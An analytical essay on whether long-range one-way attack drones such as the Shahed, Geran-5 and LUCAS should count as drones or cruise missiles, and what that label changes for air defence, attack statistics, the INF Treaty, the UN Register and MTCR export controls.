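A Switchblade operator watches the target and can usually call off the strike. A long-range one-way attack drone instead typically flies hundreds of kilometres to coordinates its crew entered before launch, then dives and explodes. These weapons are designed not to return, and the software on a basic model cannot choose between attacking and surviving, even though newspapers call them kamikaze drones. People disagree about whether they are drones, missiles or something new. Russia fires thousands of them at Ukraine every month, so counting them as missiles greatly increases the number of missile attacks.

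In 1918 American engineers tested the Kettering Bug, a small pilotless biplane that took off from a track and could reach a target 75 miles (120 km) away. They called it an aerial torpedo. Germany's V-1 of 1944 had a jet engine, a gyroscope to hold its course and a counter that put it into a dive after a preset distance. Small Wars Journal's *Dealing with Drones* (2025), by the US Air Force colonel Andrew Bogusky, calls the V-1 the first cruise missile and likens it to modern kamikaze drones. A drone with satellite navigation can correct its position in flight, which the V-1 could not, so simple guidance is a poor reason not to call the drone a cruise missile.

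### The weapons

The Shahed-136 is an Iranian-designed drone with a piston engine and a rear propeller. Russia began launching Shaheds at Ukraine in late 2022 and now builds its own version, the Geran-2. Three jet-powered models have followed. Ukrainian officials put the Geran-3's speed at about 370 km/h, according to DroneXL, and the Geran-4 and Geran-5 are faster. The Geran-5 weighs 850 kg at take-off, slightly more than Baykar's K2. Ukraine's military intelligence service believes Russia may also launch it from Su-25 attack aircraft.

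Russia's S8000 Banderol is a jet-powered weapon that a large drone can launch. It performs much like the newer Gerans, but Ukraine's intelligence service calls it a cruise missile.

The United States has copied the Shahed too. The Arizona company SpektreWorks developed LUCAS, the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System, from the FLM 136, a target drone that imitates the Shahed for training. US Central Command confirmed that it first used LUCAS in combat on 28 February 2026, in strikes on Iran, as Simkins (2026) reported in *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone*.

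Ukraine's Palianytsia and Peklo both have turbojet engines. Ukrainian officials have released few details, but when they unveiled the Peklo in December 2024, they said it had a range of 700 km and a speed of 700 km/h.

| Weapon | Range | Warhead | Speed | Engine | Guidance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed-136 / Geran-2 | Up to about 2,000 km | 50 or 90 kg | About 185 km/h | Piston | Satellite and inertial navigation | $20,000–50,000 |
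| Geran-4 | 450 km | 50 or 90 kg | Up to 500 km/h | Turbojet | Probably as Geran-5 | Unclear |
| Geran-5 | 950–1,000 km | 90–130 kg | 450–600 km/h | Turbojet | Satellite navigation, tracking computer, mobile-phone link | Unclear |
| Banderol | 500 km | Up to 150 kg | 500–650 km/h | Turbojet | Unclear | Unclear |
| LUCAS | About 800 km | 18 kg | About 140 km/h | Piston | Autonomous, details unclear | About $35,000 |
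| Palianytsia | 650–700 km | Large by Ukrainian standards | Faster than most attack drones | Turbojet | Unclear | Under $1 million |
| Peklo | 700 km | Large by Ukrainian standards | 700 km/h | Turbojet | Unclear | Unclear |

The range, warhead and speed given for LUCAS are those of the FLM 136, so the armed version may differ. Most of the figures for the newer Russian weapons come from Ukrainian military intelligence. Rozouvan's *Ukraine's defence intelligence reveals Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 OWA UAV components* reports the Geran-4 figures. The Geran-5 figures come from RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine reveals Russia's new Geran-5 jet drone capable of 600 km/h* (2026) and UNITED24 Media, and the Banderol figures come mainly from Rozouvan's *Ukraine's military intelligence publishes supposed details of Russia's S8000 Banderol cruise missile*. Ukrainian engineers can weigh a warhead from the wreckage,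 but they probably have to estimate the maximum range.

### Hoffmann's argument

Fabian Hoffmann, who writes Missile Matters, starts from NATO's definition of a missile, which does not require continuous guidance. A Shahed meets this definition for the same reasons as a K2 on its attack run, and Hoffmann thinks the word "drone" adds nothing in this case.

Hoffmann then divides missiles by engine. Ballistic missiles carry their own oxidizer. Cruise missiles and long-range drones both take in oxygen from the air, and he argues that they differ only in degree. A cruise missile usually has a faster engine, a heavier warhead and better sensors for the final approach. A long-range drone gives up some of each to be cheap enough to launch in large numbers. Even its wider shape comes from its lower speed, because a slower aircraft needs more wing area to stay up.

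Hoffmann would keep cruise missiles and long-range drones as separate types of missile. If people merge them anyway, he would rather call the drones low-cost cruise missiles than call cruise missiles high-end drones, because the cruise missile category is decades older and has settled definitions. He also rejects the label "missile-drone", which Ukrainian analysts use for the Palianytsia and Peklo. He calls both "mini cruise missiles" because of their engines, speed, payload and shape.

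NATO's definition of a missile supports Hoffmann's first step, but it is so broad that it also covers a racing drone with a grenade attached. Calling a weapon a missile in this sense therefore reveals little about its range or how hard it is to stop. NATO's definition of an unmanned aircraft does not settle the question either, because it excludes cruise missiles, and the dispute is over whether a Shahed is a cruise missile.

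The cruise missile category is old, which is a good reason to keep using the term consistently, but its age does not show that the weapons are alike. Hoffmann's claim about degree matters more, and Russia's newer weapons provide a test of it.

### Jet engines, seekers and new targets

The Geran-5 flies about as fast as the Banderol and nearly twice as far, with a somewhat smaller warhead. Ukraine's intelligence service nevertheless calls the Geran-5 a drone and the Banderol a cruise missile. Performance does not explain the different labels, but the Geran-5 may be called a drone because it shares most of its components with earlier Geran drones.

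Other sources disagree about the Banderol, sometimes within a single article:

- Kornev (2026), in *Резвый рывок*, an article in the Russian daily Izvestia, lists it among strike drones.
- Militarnyi's *Russian Banderol Missiles Entered Belarus During Morning Attack* (2026) describes it as a small cruise missile, but a photo caption calls it a loitering munition.
- Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's Brave1 says it can down Russia's Banderol missiles*, uses "missile" in the headline, and the picture caption has "missile-drone".

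The Geran-5 is also hard to classify. *Russia's Geran-5 Low-Cost cruise missile drone* uses both "missile" and "drone" in its title and places the weapon in a wider trend that bridges the two. Analysts cited in IntelliNews' *Russia deploys new jet-powered Geran-5 drone, poses problems for Ukraine air defences* consider it closer to a low-cost cruise missile than to earlier loitering munitions. Yurii Ihnat, the Ukrainian Air Force's spokesman, said in October 2026 that jet-powered drones were coming very close to cruise missiles in performance, according to Dengi.ua's *Реактивні дрони як крилаті ракети* (2026).

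This confusion is to be expected if Hoffmann is right that the weapons differ in degree. It also affects a large share of Russia's attacks. In *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages* (Rozouvan, 2026), a Ukrainian industry leader says jets made up about 15% of the long-range drones Russia was using in June 2026. In *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026), the independent newsletter Owl Insight reports that jets made up 44% of the drones launched in night attacks in November.

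The jets also show that an airframe is hard to classify permanently. Ihnat explained that Russian crews can shrink or remove the warhead to make room for the fuel needed to reach western Ukraine, and can also fit reconnaissance equipment. A Geran with no warhead is not a munition, so it is not a missile under NATO's definition, but a radar operator may be unable to tell it from an armed one.

Better sensors seem to make long-range attack drones more like both cruise missiles and loitering munitions. Hoffmann says a seeker that guides a drone in its final approach makes it more like a cruise missile. TWZ's *Russia’s New Geran-5 Long-Range Kamikaze Drone Could Be Air-Launched* argues that cameras are turning the Shahed and Geran into something closer to loitering munitions. It also raises the possibility that troops could keep some control over a Geran-5 as it circles the battlefield. Both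 descriptions can be correct, since Israel's Delilah is a cruise missile that can also loiter.

A Geran that changes targets in flight is therefore still a missile under Hoffmann's scheme. But a person or a rule must now choose among targets, and calling it a missile hides this difference. Bode and Watts made a similar objection about the Switchblade.

### Four ways to classify them

Hoffmann accepts the proposal to treat long-range attack drones as a kind of cruise missile, but only as his second choice. Bill Boothby, an expert on weapons law, comes closer to endorsing it outright. Kenneth Watkin, formerly the Canadian forces' top lawyer, quotes Boothby in *Drone Warfare* as saying that, under military doctrine, a weapon that navigates to its target and explodes there is a cruise missile. Watkin adds that Shaheds may differ because they can loiter, but that difference does not apply to models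 that fly straight to preset coordinates.

Watkin has a legal reason for asking whether these weapons are aircraft. Several military manuals allow only military aircraft to carry out attacks, and the usual definition of a military aircraft requires national markings and a commander from the armed forces. Both go back to a 1923 draft treaty that never became binding. Many attack drones carry no markings, and members of resistance groups may operate them. If every one-way drone is an aircraft, Ukraine could soon have millions of aircraft, many of them unmarked.

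Watkin suggests starting by separating weapons systems, which carry weapons, from one-way drones, which are weapons themselves. The Shahed would then no longer count as an aircraft, and no one would have to decide how closely it resembles a cruise missile.

The most common practice is to treat these weapons as a kind of drone. Ukraine's Air Force includes Gerans in its drone totals, Janes uses the term "one-way attack UAV", and the US military calls LUCAS a drone. In Small Wars Journal, Bogusky puts the Shahed with large unmanned aircraft such as the MQ-9 and reserves "drone" for small, widely available machines. His grouping makes sense for defenders, who need air defences against both. But it is unhelpful to anyone designing software or planning purchases, because an MQ-9 is meant to return from hundreds of flights and a Shahed is meant to fly only once.

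Many people refer to a separate class of missile, but no one clearly argues for creating it. President Volodymyr Zelensky presented the Palianytsia in August 2024 as a weapon of an entirely new class, and Ukraine has set a target of at least 30,000 "missile-drone hybrids" with turbojet engines, according to Watkin. Anton Zemlianyi, a Ukrainian security analyst, calls the Banderol a "missile-drone" and distinguishes it from jet-powered Gerans. None of them gives a speed, price or payload at which a drone becomes a missile-drone. Without such a threshold, officials would have to settle two disputed boundaries, one between missile-drones and drones and the other between missile-drones and cruise missiles.

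A new missile class could still work for one-way weapons, because each has a built-in warhead and is destroyed in a successful attack. It would not fit a TB2 or a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, because officials would then have to count both the aircraft and the weapons it releases as missiles. By the same reasoning, any crewed bomber would become a missile if it were converted to fly the same missions without a pilot.

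The class could include even the K2 and the Roadrunner, since a successful attack destroys them. An aircraft that carries separate weapons but sometimes rams its target is harder to place. If it rammed a target on one flight and released its weapons on the next, a definition based on the outcome would change its class from missile to aircraft. Officials need to classify it before launch, so the definition has to depend on the hardware.

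The remaining proposal drops fixed classes and sets rules according to what a weapon does. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, comes closest to this position. It argues that the Pentagon should define an autonomous weapon by its ability to select and engage targets without further human action, even when that ability is in the software that commands the drones. But its subject is autonomy, and it does not propose abolishing the word "missile". Bode and Watts's limits on the area and duration of a search are also rules about behaviour. Particular rules of this kind therefore have supporters, but replacing classes completely has no clear advocate.

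Rules about behaviour would allow a Geran's legal treatment to change when a software update gives it a new ability, even if its shape stays the same. But these rules are much harder to enforce from outside, because a foreign inspector can measure a wing or a warhead but cannot tell from the airframe whether the software will accept a new target in flight.

Hoffmann's first choice is the most defensible because it classifies one-way drones as munitions, which they are, and keeps a separate name for the cheap, slow designs. Jet-powered models will still be hard to classify, and some rules will have to depend on whether a weapon can abort its attack or be retargeted, whatever it is called.

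### What the label changes for air defence

In *Small Wars Journal*, Bogusky argues that vague words lead to bad defences, and mentions a $3 million Patriot missile that shot down a $200 quadcopter. The price gap is smaller for a Shahed but still severe. Simkins compares a $35,000 Shahed with a $4 million PAC-3 interceptor, which costs 114 times as much.

Calling every Shahed a missile could encourage this waste if commanders took the word as a reason to fire their best interceptors. They could also choose defenses that are too weak if every Geran were called a drone. Experts interviewed for RBC-Ukraine's *Реактивні дрони РФ* say interceptor drones can catch the slower jet drones, but the faster ones require systems that can engage cruise missiles.

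Even a weapon called a "cruise missile" does not always require an expensive interceptor. Mukhina reports that Ukrainian troops shot down Banderols in July 2026 with Bofors L70 guns, which date from the late 1940s. A target's speed, height and distance from the gun are better guides than its name to what defenders need. Ukrainian crews often don't know the exact model anyway, because jet-powered Gerans are hard to tell apart until they have been shot down.

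Counting jets and propeller drones together also hides how much worse the defences do against jets. By Owl Insight's count, Ukraine shot down 82% of the drones Russia launched in night attacks in November 2026 (5,284 of 6,421). The rate was 73% for jets and 89% for everything else, including decoys. Jets made up 44% of the launches but 66% of the drones that defenders did not shoot down.

The 73% interception rate for jet-powered drones is an improvement. In September, Ukraine intercepted about 55% of more than 2,730 of them, according to Zelensky's figures in *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November* (Myronyshena, 2026). But if Russia keeps switching from propellers to jets, the combined rate can fall even while crews get better at stopping both types.

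### Attack statistics

According to CSIS, Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles at Ukraine in October 2025, or about 24 drones for every missile. Under Hoffmann's broad definition, all of these weapons would count as missiles, for a total of more than 5,500.

Ukrinform's *У Повітряних силах розповіли, скільки «Бандеролей» і реактивних дронів запустили росіяни* gives Ihnat's more detailed count for October 2026: 4,740 ordinary drones, just over 4,000 jet-powered ones, almost 360 Banderols and similar Dan-Ts, about 150 ballistic missiles, and 80 cruise and air-launched missiles. He listed the Banderols and Dan-Ts separately from both the drones and the missiles, in effect treating them as their own class. The totals below use his rounded figures.

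| Weapons counted as missiles | Missiles | Drones | Drones per missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic, cruise and air-launched missiles | 230 | 9,100 | 40 |
| The same, plus Banderol and Dan-T | 590 | 8,740 | 15 |
| The same, plus jet-powered drones | 4,590 | 4,740 | 1 |
| Everything | 9,330 | 0 | 0 |

The Banderols and Dan-Ts were only 4% of the total, but their label reverses the apparent trend. If they are drones, Russia went from 24 drones per missile in October 2025 to 40 a year later. If they are missiles, it went from 24 to 15. An analyst could use the same launches to show that Russia was relying more on cheap drones or that it was moving back towards missiles. (The two counts may also treat decoys differently.)

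The last row overstates the number of missiles, because Ihnat's ordinary drones include Gerberas and Parodies, which Russia uses largely as decoys, and a decoy with no warhead is not a munition. Ukraine's daily reports also count decoys together with munitions. The Air Force reported 113 drones overnight on 25 November 2026, a total that combined 76 jets with decoys, according to *Russian attacks kill 10, injure 58 across Ukraine over past day* (Rannou, 2026).

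Counts of jet-powered drones also vary for other reasons. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Russia launched about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and UNITED24 Media's *Russia Increases Jet-Powered Drone Attacks on Ukraine Eightfold, Launching 2,800 in August* reports about 2,800 in August. Ukraine's prime minister later gave an August figure of only about 530, which is hard to reconcile with either source. Owl Insight counts only night attacks, and its October total of just under 6,000 drones is about two thirds of the Air Force's.

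A rule that classified Gerans as missiles would also cover their Ukrainian counterparts, so neither government could use it only against the other. Russia's defence ministry reported shooting down more than 122,000 Ukrainian drones in the first eleven months of 2026, according to Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026). Owl Insight considers the ministry's figures heavily manipulated, but Ukraine clearly launches long-range drones in very large numbers.

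The most useful statistics would list propeller drones, jet drones, decoys and traditional missiles separately, as Ihnat's monthly figures partly do. Readers could then apply whichever definition they preferred.

### Public warning

For people on the ground, the label matters mainly because it implies how much time they have to take shelter. At 185 km/h, a Shahed takes about 32 minutes to fly 100 km. A Geran-5 at 600 km/h takes 10 minutes, and a cruise missile at 850 km/h takes about 7. Someone who has learned from earlier attacks that a drone warning leaves half an hour could be caught outside by a jet-powered drone.

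Calling all of them missiles would remove that false reassurance, but it could also send millions of people to shelters for every slow drone or decoy. People who hear the strongest warning several times a night may start to ignore it. Including the expected arrival time in the warning would avoid both problems, but defenders would have to update it whenever a drone turned towards a different city.

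## The INF Treaty dispute over armed drones

Two decades before Russia launched its first Shaheds at Ukraine, Russia and the United States were arguing about whether an armed drone is a cruise missile. The answer had legal consequences because the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The treaty covered both nuclear and conventional missiles, but not those launched from ships or aircraft. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty and the United States destroyed 846, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

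### What the treaty counted as a cruise missile

The treaty (Reagan Library, 1987) defines a cruise missile as "an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that uses aerodynamic lift to stay up "over most of its flight path". The definition does not mention whether the vehicle returns or whether its warhead is built in. An armed Predator, the American drone that began the dispute, is unmanned and has an engine and wings.

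The treaty banned a cruise missile only if it was ground-launched, had a range within the treaty's limits, and counted as a "weapon-delivery vehicle". If a country had tested or deployed even one missile for weapon delivery, every missile of that type counted as a weapon-delivery vehicle, so a government could not exempt some of its missiles by removing their warheads.

The INF Treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the farthest it could fly one way in its "standard design mode" before running out of fuel, measured from launch to the "point of impact". A drone that can attack a target 300 km away and fly home carries fuel for about 600 km, so by this measure it would exceed the treaty's 500 km threshold.

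### Russia's objection and the American reply

American officials had their own doubts about armed drones. After the two countries signed the treaty, Congress gave the Pentagon's joint drone office authority over "nonlethal" drones only, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Hellfire Meets Predator*. In 2000 the Air Force wanted to arm the Predator with Hellfire anti-tank missiles and planned to begin flight tests on 17 November. Lopez reported that month that it had suspended the tests because the Predator's range fell within the range the treaty covered and lawyers had to check whether an armed version was legal. Flight International reported that the Pentagon's lawyers then decided the tests would not violate any treaty, but it did not give their reasoning.

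Russia says it has objected to armed drones under the INF Treaty since 2001. In its *Comment by the Information and Press Department on the US Report* (2019), the Russian Foreign Ministry argues that heavy combat drones "fully come under the definition" of a ground-launched cruise missile and can perform similar missions. Russia had made the claim publicly in July 2014, after the United States accused it of testing a banned cruise missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Breaches INF Treaty, U.S. Says*. Washington later identified that missile as the 9M729. Russia repeated the complaint about drones in April 2017, according to the association's *INF Dispute Adds to U.S.-Russia Tensions* (2017).

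The State Department replied in a December 2017 fact sheet, which Defense Mirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* (2017) quotes at length. The United States held that the word "missile" in the treaty "applies to one-way systems". The fact sheet listed five armed American drones, including the Predator and the larger Reaper, and called them "two-way, reusable systems" that the treaty did not restrict. Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, had used the same phrase in testimony to Congress, apparently in December 2014.

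The two governments also disagree about how persistently Russia objected. *Missile Misdemeanours* (2019), by the British House of Commons Defence Committee, reports the American account that the countries dealt with the issue in 2003 at the Special Verification Commission, the treaty's forum for compliance disputes, and that Russia then dropped it until the United States accused Russia of a violation. Russia says it raised the issue continually. The Congressional Research Service reports that the commission did not meet between 2000 and 2016, which seems to conflict with the American account.

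The committee concluded that the Russian challenge was "opportunist rather than substantive". The timing suggests opportunism, at least in making the claim public, but Russia's motive does not determine whether the treaty covered armed drones.

### The text

The literal wording of the treaty's definition of a cruise missile favours Russia. It uses the word "vehicle", whereas the definition of a ballistic missile begins with "missile". The negotiators could have used "missile" in both definitions if they had wanted its ordinary meaning to limit both. The American reading adds a restriction that comes from the name "cruise missile" and is not in the definition.

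Other parts of the treaty fit the American reading better. In its standard design mode, a Reaper returns to base with fuel left, so measuring its range to a point of impact makes little sense. The treaty also required both countries to destroy the launchers of banned missiles, but a Reaper has no obvious launcher. The Congressional Research Service points out that a cruise missile leaves its launcher behind, whereas a drone takes off and lands like an aircraft.

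Another defence of the American drones is weaker. The Congressional Research Service suggests that drones may not be "unmanned", because pilots on the ground fly them. By that logic, a country could have exempted a cruise missile from the treaty by adding a video link and remote controls. A drone's legal status would also have changed whenever its software took over from the pilot.

Thomas Moore, a former Senate arms-control adviser, wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *Russia Claims U.S. INF Violations* (2014) that Russia had given no evidence that any American drone was a weapon-delivery vehicle. But armed Predators had been flying since 2001. His argument works only if "weapon delivery" means carrying a warhead all the way to the target rather than releasing a separate missile on the way, a distinction the treaty does not make.

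### The negotiating history and later practice

The best historical evidence for the American reading is a State Department analysis that President Reagan sent to the Senate seven weeks after the signing. The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988) defines a cruise missile as "a missile that is" an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle. The treaty's own definition does not include the words "a missile that is". The added words suggest that American officials already thought the definition applied only to vehicles that were missiles in the ordinary sense, and did not invent this idea as an excuse after arming the Predator.

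But this was one government's explanation to its own legislature. It does not show that Soviet negotiators agreed, and it does not limit the word "missile" to one-way systems. Under the same analysis, tests with "any type of warhead device" count as weapon delivery, which makes Moore's argument harder to accept.

The negotiators may never have considered armed drones, since the two countries were arguing about single-use missiles such as the Soviet SS-20 and the American Pershing II. The US Air Force had launched a missile from a modified Firebee target drone in 1971, but it never put the armed version into service.

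The two countries' later conduct is mixed evidence. The United States developed and used armed drones openly, but only after pausing to consider whether it was allowed to. According to the State Department, Russian firms had also pursued armed drones for years with their government's support. Russia's reading of the treaty would also have banned any of these drones that were ground-launched and had a range of over 500 km. Russia could answer that it was only following the American example, but this is a poor defence because Russia says that example was illegal.

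The American reading is better overall, because the range and launcher rules suit a weapon that does not return, although it depends on the word "one-way", which the negotiators left out. The British committee went too far in calling Russia's allegations about American compliance, including the one about drones, "spurious", because the US Air Force had taken the drone question seriously enough to halt its tests.

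### What the American test would have banned

Under the American reading, the Reaper is exempt because it is designed to return, but one-way systems still count as missiles. A ground-launched one-way attack drone with a range of 500 to 5,500 km would therefore have been illegal under both readings. The table applies both readings to several kinds of drone, all within the treaty's range limits.

| Type of drone | Russian reading | American reading |
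|---|---|---|
| Reusable armed drone, launched from the ground | Banned | Allowed |
| One-way attack drone, launched from the ground | Banned | Banned |
| One-way attack drone, made only for launch from ships or aircraft | Allowed | Allowed |
| Scout drone of a type never tested or deployed with weapons | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ground-launched drone that can land, but is destroyed if it attacks | Banned | Unclear, probably banned |

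The second row would include Russia's Geran-2 and probably the American LUCAS. This is an inference from the American position, not a ruling by any treaty body. The treaty had lapsed about three years before Russia began launching Shaheds.

A government defending such a drone might have argued that it was too slow, too cheap or too lightly armed to be a cruise missile. The treaty would have given little support to this argument, because its definition of a cruise missile set no minimum speed, price or payload. The fact sheet did not mention these features either, and relied instead on the fact that the Reaper and the other American drones come back.

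The last row, which covers drones like Baykar's K2, is harder to classify. Such a drone is two-way and reusable on a training flight but not on a successful attack. Under the treaty, one test for weapon delivery determined the status of every missile of the same type, so lawyers would probably have looked at what the drone does when it attacks. Its makers could have answered that it lands whenever it finds no target. The American phrase leaves unclear whether a "reusable" drone must be able to survive an attack or only a flight.

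### Inspecting a drone that software can change

The treaty's inspectors mainly counted objects. The airframe of a banned cruise missile counted as a complete missile. Each side told the other where it kept its missiles and launchers, and inspectors could visit those sites at short notice. American inspectors also watched the gate of a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. These inspections ended in May 2001, a few months before armed Predators entered combat.

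Counting works when inspectors can tell an object's class by looking at it. They can check for a built-in warhead, wheels or a parachute. A drone with no means of landing is almost certainly one-way. But wheels show only that a drone can land, and its owner may still send it on a one-way flight.

Sending a drone on a one-way attack can take nothing more than an order to the pilot. It also extends the drone's reach, because the drone doesn't need fuel for the trip home. A drone that normally attacks targets up to 1,000 km away could hit one almost 2,000 km away.

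If software chooses whether a drone releases its weapon or rams the target, changing a single number may change that choice. In the release-or-ram model, a drone with a loss penalty of 100 points releases its weapon, and one with no penalty rams. The two airframes would look identical. Inspectors who received a copy of the software could test it in a simulator, but they would also have to confirm that the aircraft carried the same version, and the owner could load another after they left.

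The INF parties had a related dispute about launchers. The United States had installed a land-based version of its Mk-41 naval launcher in Romania to fire missile-defence interceptors. Russia said the launcher could also fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, which would make it illegal on land. The State Department replied that the version in Romania lacked the necessary software, fire-control hardware and support equipment, but Russia did not accept this. The Congressional Research Service notes that some earlier arms-control agreements had required visible differences between permitted and banned versions of similar equipment, but the INF Treaty did not.

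Exhibiting a weapon does not always settle whether it complies with a treaty. In January 2019, Russia offered to exhibit the 9M729 missile if the United States would demonstrate that its launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. American officials refused, partly because an inspection would not confirm the missile's range. Inspecting a parked drone would reveal even less about when its software would direct it to ram a target.

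Watching flight tests can help detect violations. American intelligence concluded that Russia's 9M729 missile violated the treaty by combining evidence from two sets of tests, one from a fixed launcher to well over 500 km and one from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km. The treaty allowed each kind of test under certain conditions, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile ground-launched missile of banned range. The tests began in 2008, and Washington did not formally accuse Russia until 2014. A developer could test ramming software mostly in simulation, which would leave foreign intelligence services much less to observe.

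A future treaty could borrow the INF rule about types, so that one deliberate one-way attack or test would make every drone of that model count as a missile. This would strongly deter the owner of 300 reusable drones, who would risk losing the whole fleet over one test. But the other side would have to prove that the attack or test was deliberate, and a drone that dives into a target after losing its radio link may look the same from a satellite as one that followed an order.

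Classifying drones by their hardware would be more practical, though it means accepting that some reusable ones could make one-way attacks. This risk is tolerable while reusable drones are expensive, since few governments would throw away a fleet of Reapers to do the work of cruise missiles. The risk grows as attritable aircraft become cheaper, because their owners lose less by using them once.

### The end of the treaty

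The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, six months after the United States gave notice that it would withdraw. The main reason for withdrawing was the 9M729, although President Trump also complained that China was free to build such missiles. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the United States soon test-launched a ground-based missile that the treaty would have banned.

In 2019 President Putin promised that Russia would not deploy missiles of the banned ranges in any region until American ones arrived there. NATO governments rejected the offer, saying Russia had already deployed the 9M729. On 4 August 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer observe this moratorium (Liang, 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*). Its Foreign Ministry cited exercises in the Philippines and Australia with Typhon, an American ground launcher that can fire Tomahawks. By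 then Russia had used a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, against Ukraine.

The Russian complaints that Liang describes are about missiles and launchers, not armed drones. No treaty now requires either country to limit ground-launched drones or missiles of these ranges, so they no longer need to agree on which weapons are drones and which are missiles.

### The UN Register

The United Nations still asks governments to distinguish drones from missiles, but with much less at stake. Through its Register of Conventional Arms, which the General Assembly created in 1991, it invites states to report their imports and exports of major weapons each year. The category for combat aircraft includes unmanned aircraft designed to attack with missiles, bombs or other weapons. The missile category includes cruise missiles with a range of at least 25 km and remotely piloted vehicles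 with the characteristics of missiles.

A Reaper clearly counts as an aircraft. A long-range one-way attack drone seems to count as a missile, as does a loitering munition such as Harop if its range is at least 25 km. But the Register's definitions, like the INF Treaty's, do not mention whether the vehicle returns, so an exporter could argue that a one-way drone is an unmanned aircraft with a built-in weapon.

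Misclassifying a weapon in the Register would put a shipment in the wrong category, whereas under the INF Treaty it could have meant destroying a whole type of weapon. Governments therefore have less reason to argue over the Register's wording or to make it precise. The Register's figures are also a poor guide to how many attack drones a country has, because reporting is voluntary and drones a country builds for its own forces are neither imports nor exports.

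## Export controls that moved large drones from missile to aircraft

Unlike the UN Register, which records sales after they happen, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) can prevent them. Its 35 member states have agreed to refuse almost all exports of missiles and drones above a certain capacity, and each applies the arrangement through its own laws. According to a congressional release on Capitol Releases, the regime cannot verify compliance or penalize violations, and Russia is a member. The MTCR's thresholds for large drones have stayed the same since 2020, but the United States has changed how it applies them several times. It now reviews exports of these drones much as it reviews sales of F-16s.

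### Where 500 kg and 300 km came from

In June 1983, a Pentagon working group tried to define a "nuclear-capable missile". CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* quotes Richard Speier, who wrote a history of the negotiations, on how the group chose its numbers. A staff member at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear laboratory estimated that the lightest nuclear payload a new nuclear state was likely to develop would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg. The group settled on 500 kg. It based the range on Korea, the most compact theatre to which it expected such missiles to spread. A missile fired from well behind the demilitarized zone there needed a range of about 300 km to reach targets well beyond it.

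The group also proposed an accuracy of 10 km, because a 20-kiloton bomb that missed by more than that would do much less damage to a spread-out city. Today's test for a complete missile or drone does not include accuracy. All three numbers were based on a crude nuclear weapon, and the group was not trying to address drones that can put 50 kg of explosive through a chosen roof.

The MTCR uses the other two numbers to define Category I, which covers complete missiles and drones that can deliver at least 500 kg to a distance of at least 300 km. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), members should apply "a strong presumption to deny" Category I exports whatever their purpose, and may approve them only on "rare occasions", after the buyer's government has given binding promises about their use. Members may not export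 factories for making Category I items at all.

Category II includes less sensitive parts and any complete drone with a range of at least 300 km, whatever its payload. Members decide on these exports case by case, but should still presume denial if they believe the buyer intends to use them to deliver nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Members have also agreed not to sell an item that another member has refused to sell, so that no member profits from another's refusal.

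### Capacity, not purpose

Under the MTCR's technical annex, a drone's range is the distance it can fly one way, regardless of the reach of its radio link. Fuel for the flight home therefore counts towards its range, as it did under the INF Treaty. Every drone in this table meets the 300 km threshold, so payload determines the category.

| Drone | Designed to return? | Payload | MTCR category |
|---|---|---|---|
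| Global Hawk (unarmed) | Yes | Over 500 kg | I |
| MQ-9 Reaper | Yes | Over 500 kg | I |
| Bayraktar TB2 | Yes | 150 kg | II |
| Baykar K2 | Only if it does not attack | 200 kg | II |
| Shahed-136 | No | 50 or 90 kg | II |

The last three entries are inferred from published figures and are not official rulings. They show that the categories have little to do with whether a drone destroys itself. The Global Hawk, which only does reconnaissance, is in the strictest category, and the Shahed is not.

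This makes sense if the worry is that a buyer could replace a large drone's cameras with a bomb and send it on a one-way flight. Experts have warned for at least 25 years that hostile states could turn drones into cruise missiles, but the Congressional Research Service notes that RAND played down the danger in reports from 2014 and 2018.

The MTCR expressly excludes manned aircraft, even those like the F-16 that can carry far more than 500 kg over 300 km. An uncrewed aircraft with the same capacity faces a presumption that its export will be denied.

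### Iranian drones and Resolution 2231

The legal question in a dispute over Iran's drone exports to Russia depended on Category II. UN Security Council Resolution 2231, adopted in July 2015 to endorse the nuclear deal with Iran, barred transfers of certain goods to or from Iran without the Council's advance approval. It defined those goods using the MTCR's lists, including both categories, and the restriction ran until October 2023.

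In October 2022, after Shaheds had begun hitting Ukrainian cities, Ukraine, the United States, Britain and France told the Council that Iran had violated the resolution. They named the Shahed and the Mohajer-6, a drone that drops guided bombs and flies home. Neither can carry the 500 kg required for Category I, but the resolution also covered Category II, for which their range was enough. The lists also group cruise missiles with other unmanned aircraft, so the Council did not need to decide which a Shahed was, or whether it mattered that the Mohajer-6 returns and the Shahed does not.

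Iran first denied supplying the drones, then said in November 2022 that it had sent a small number before the invasion. It also argued that the resolution restricted only items that could contribute to a nuclear delivery system, and that these drones could not. That argument fits the purpose of the resolution, because the drones' 50 kg warhead is a tenth of the MTCR's nuclear threshold.

The reading that applies the nuclear condition to listed items fits the wording less well. The relevant paragraph covers everything on the lists and any other item that a state decides could contribute to nuclear delivery. The nuclear condition belongs to those other items. If it applied to listed items too, the drafters would have had little reason to include a list.

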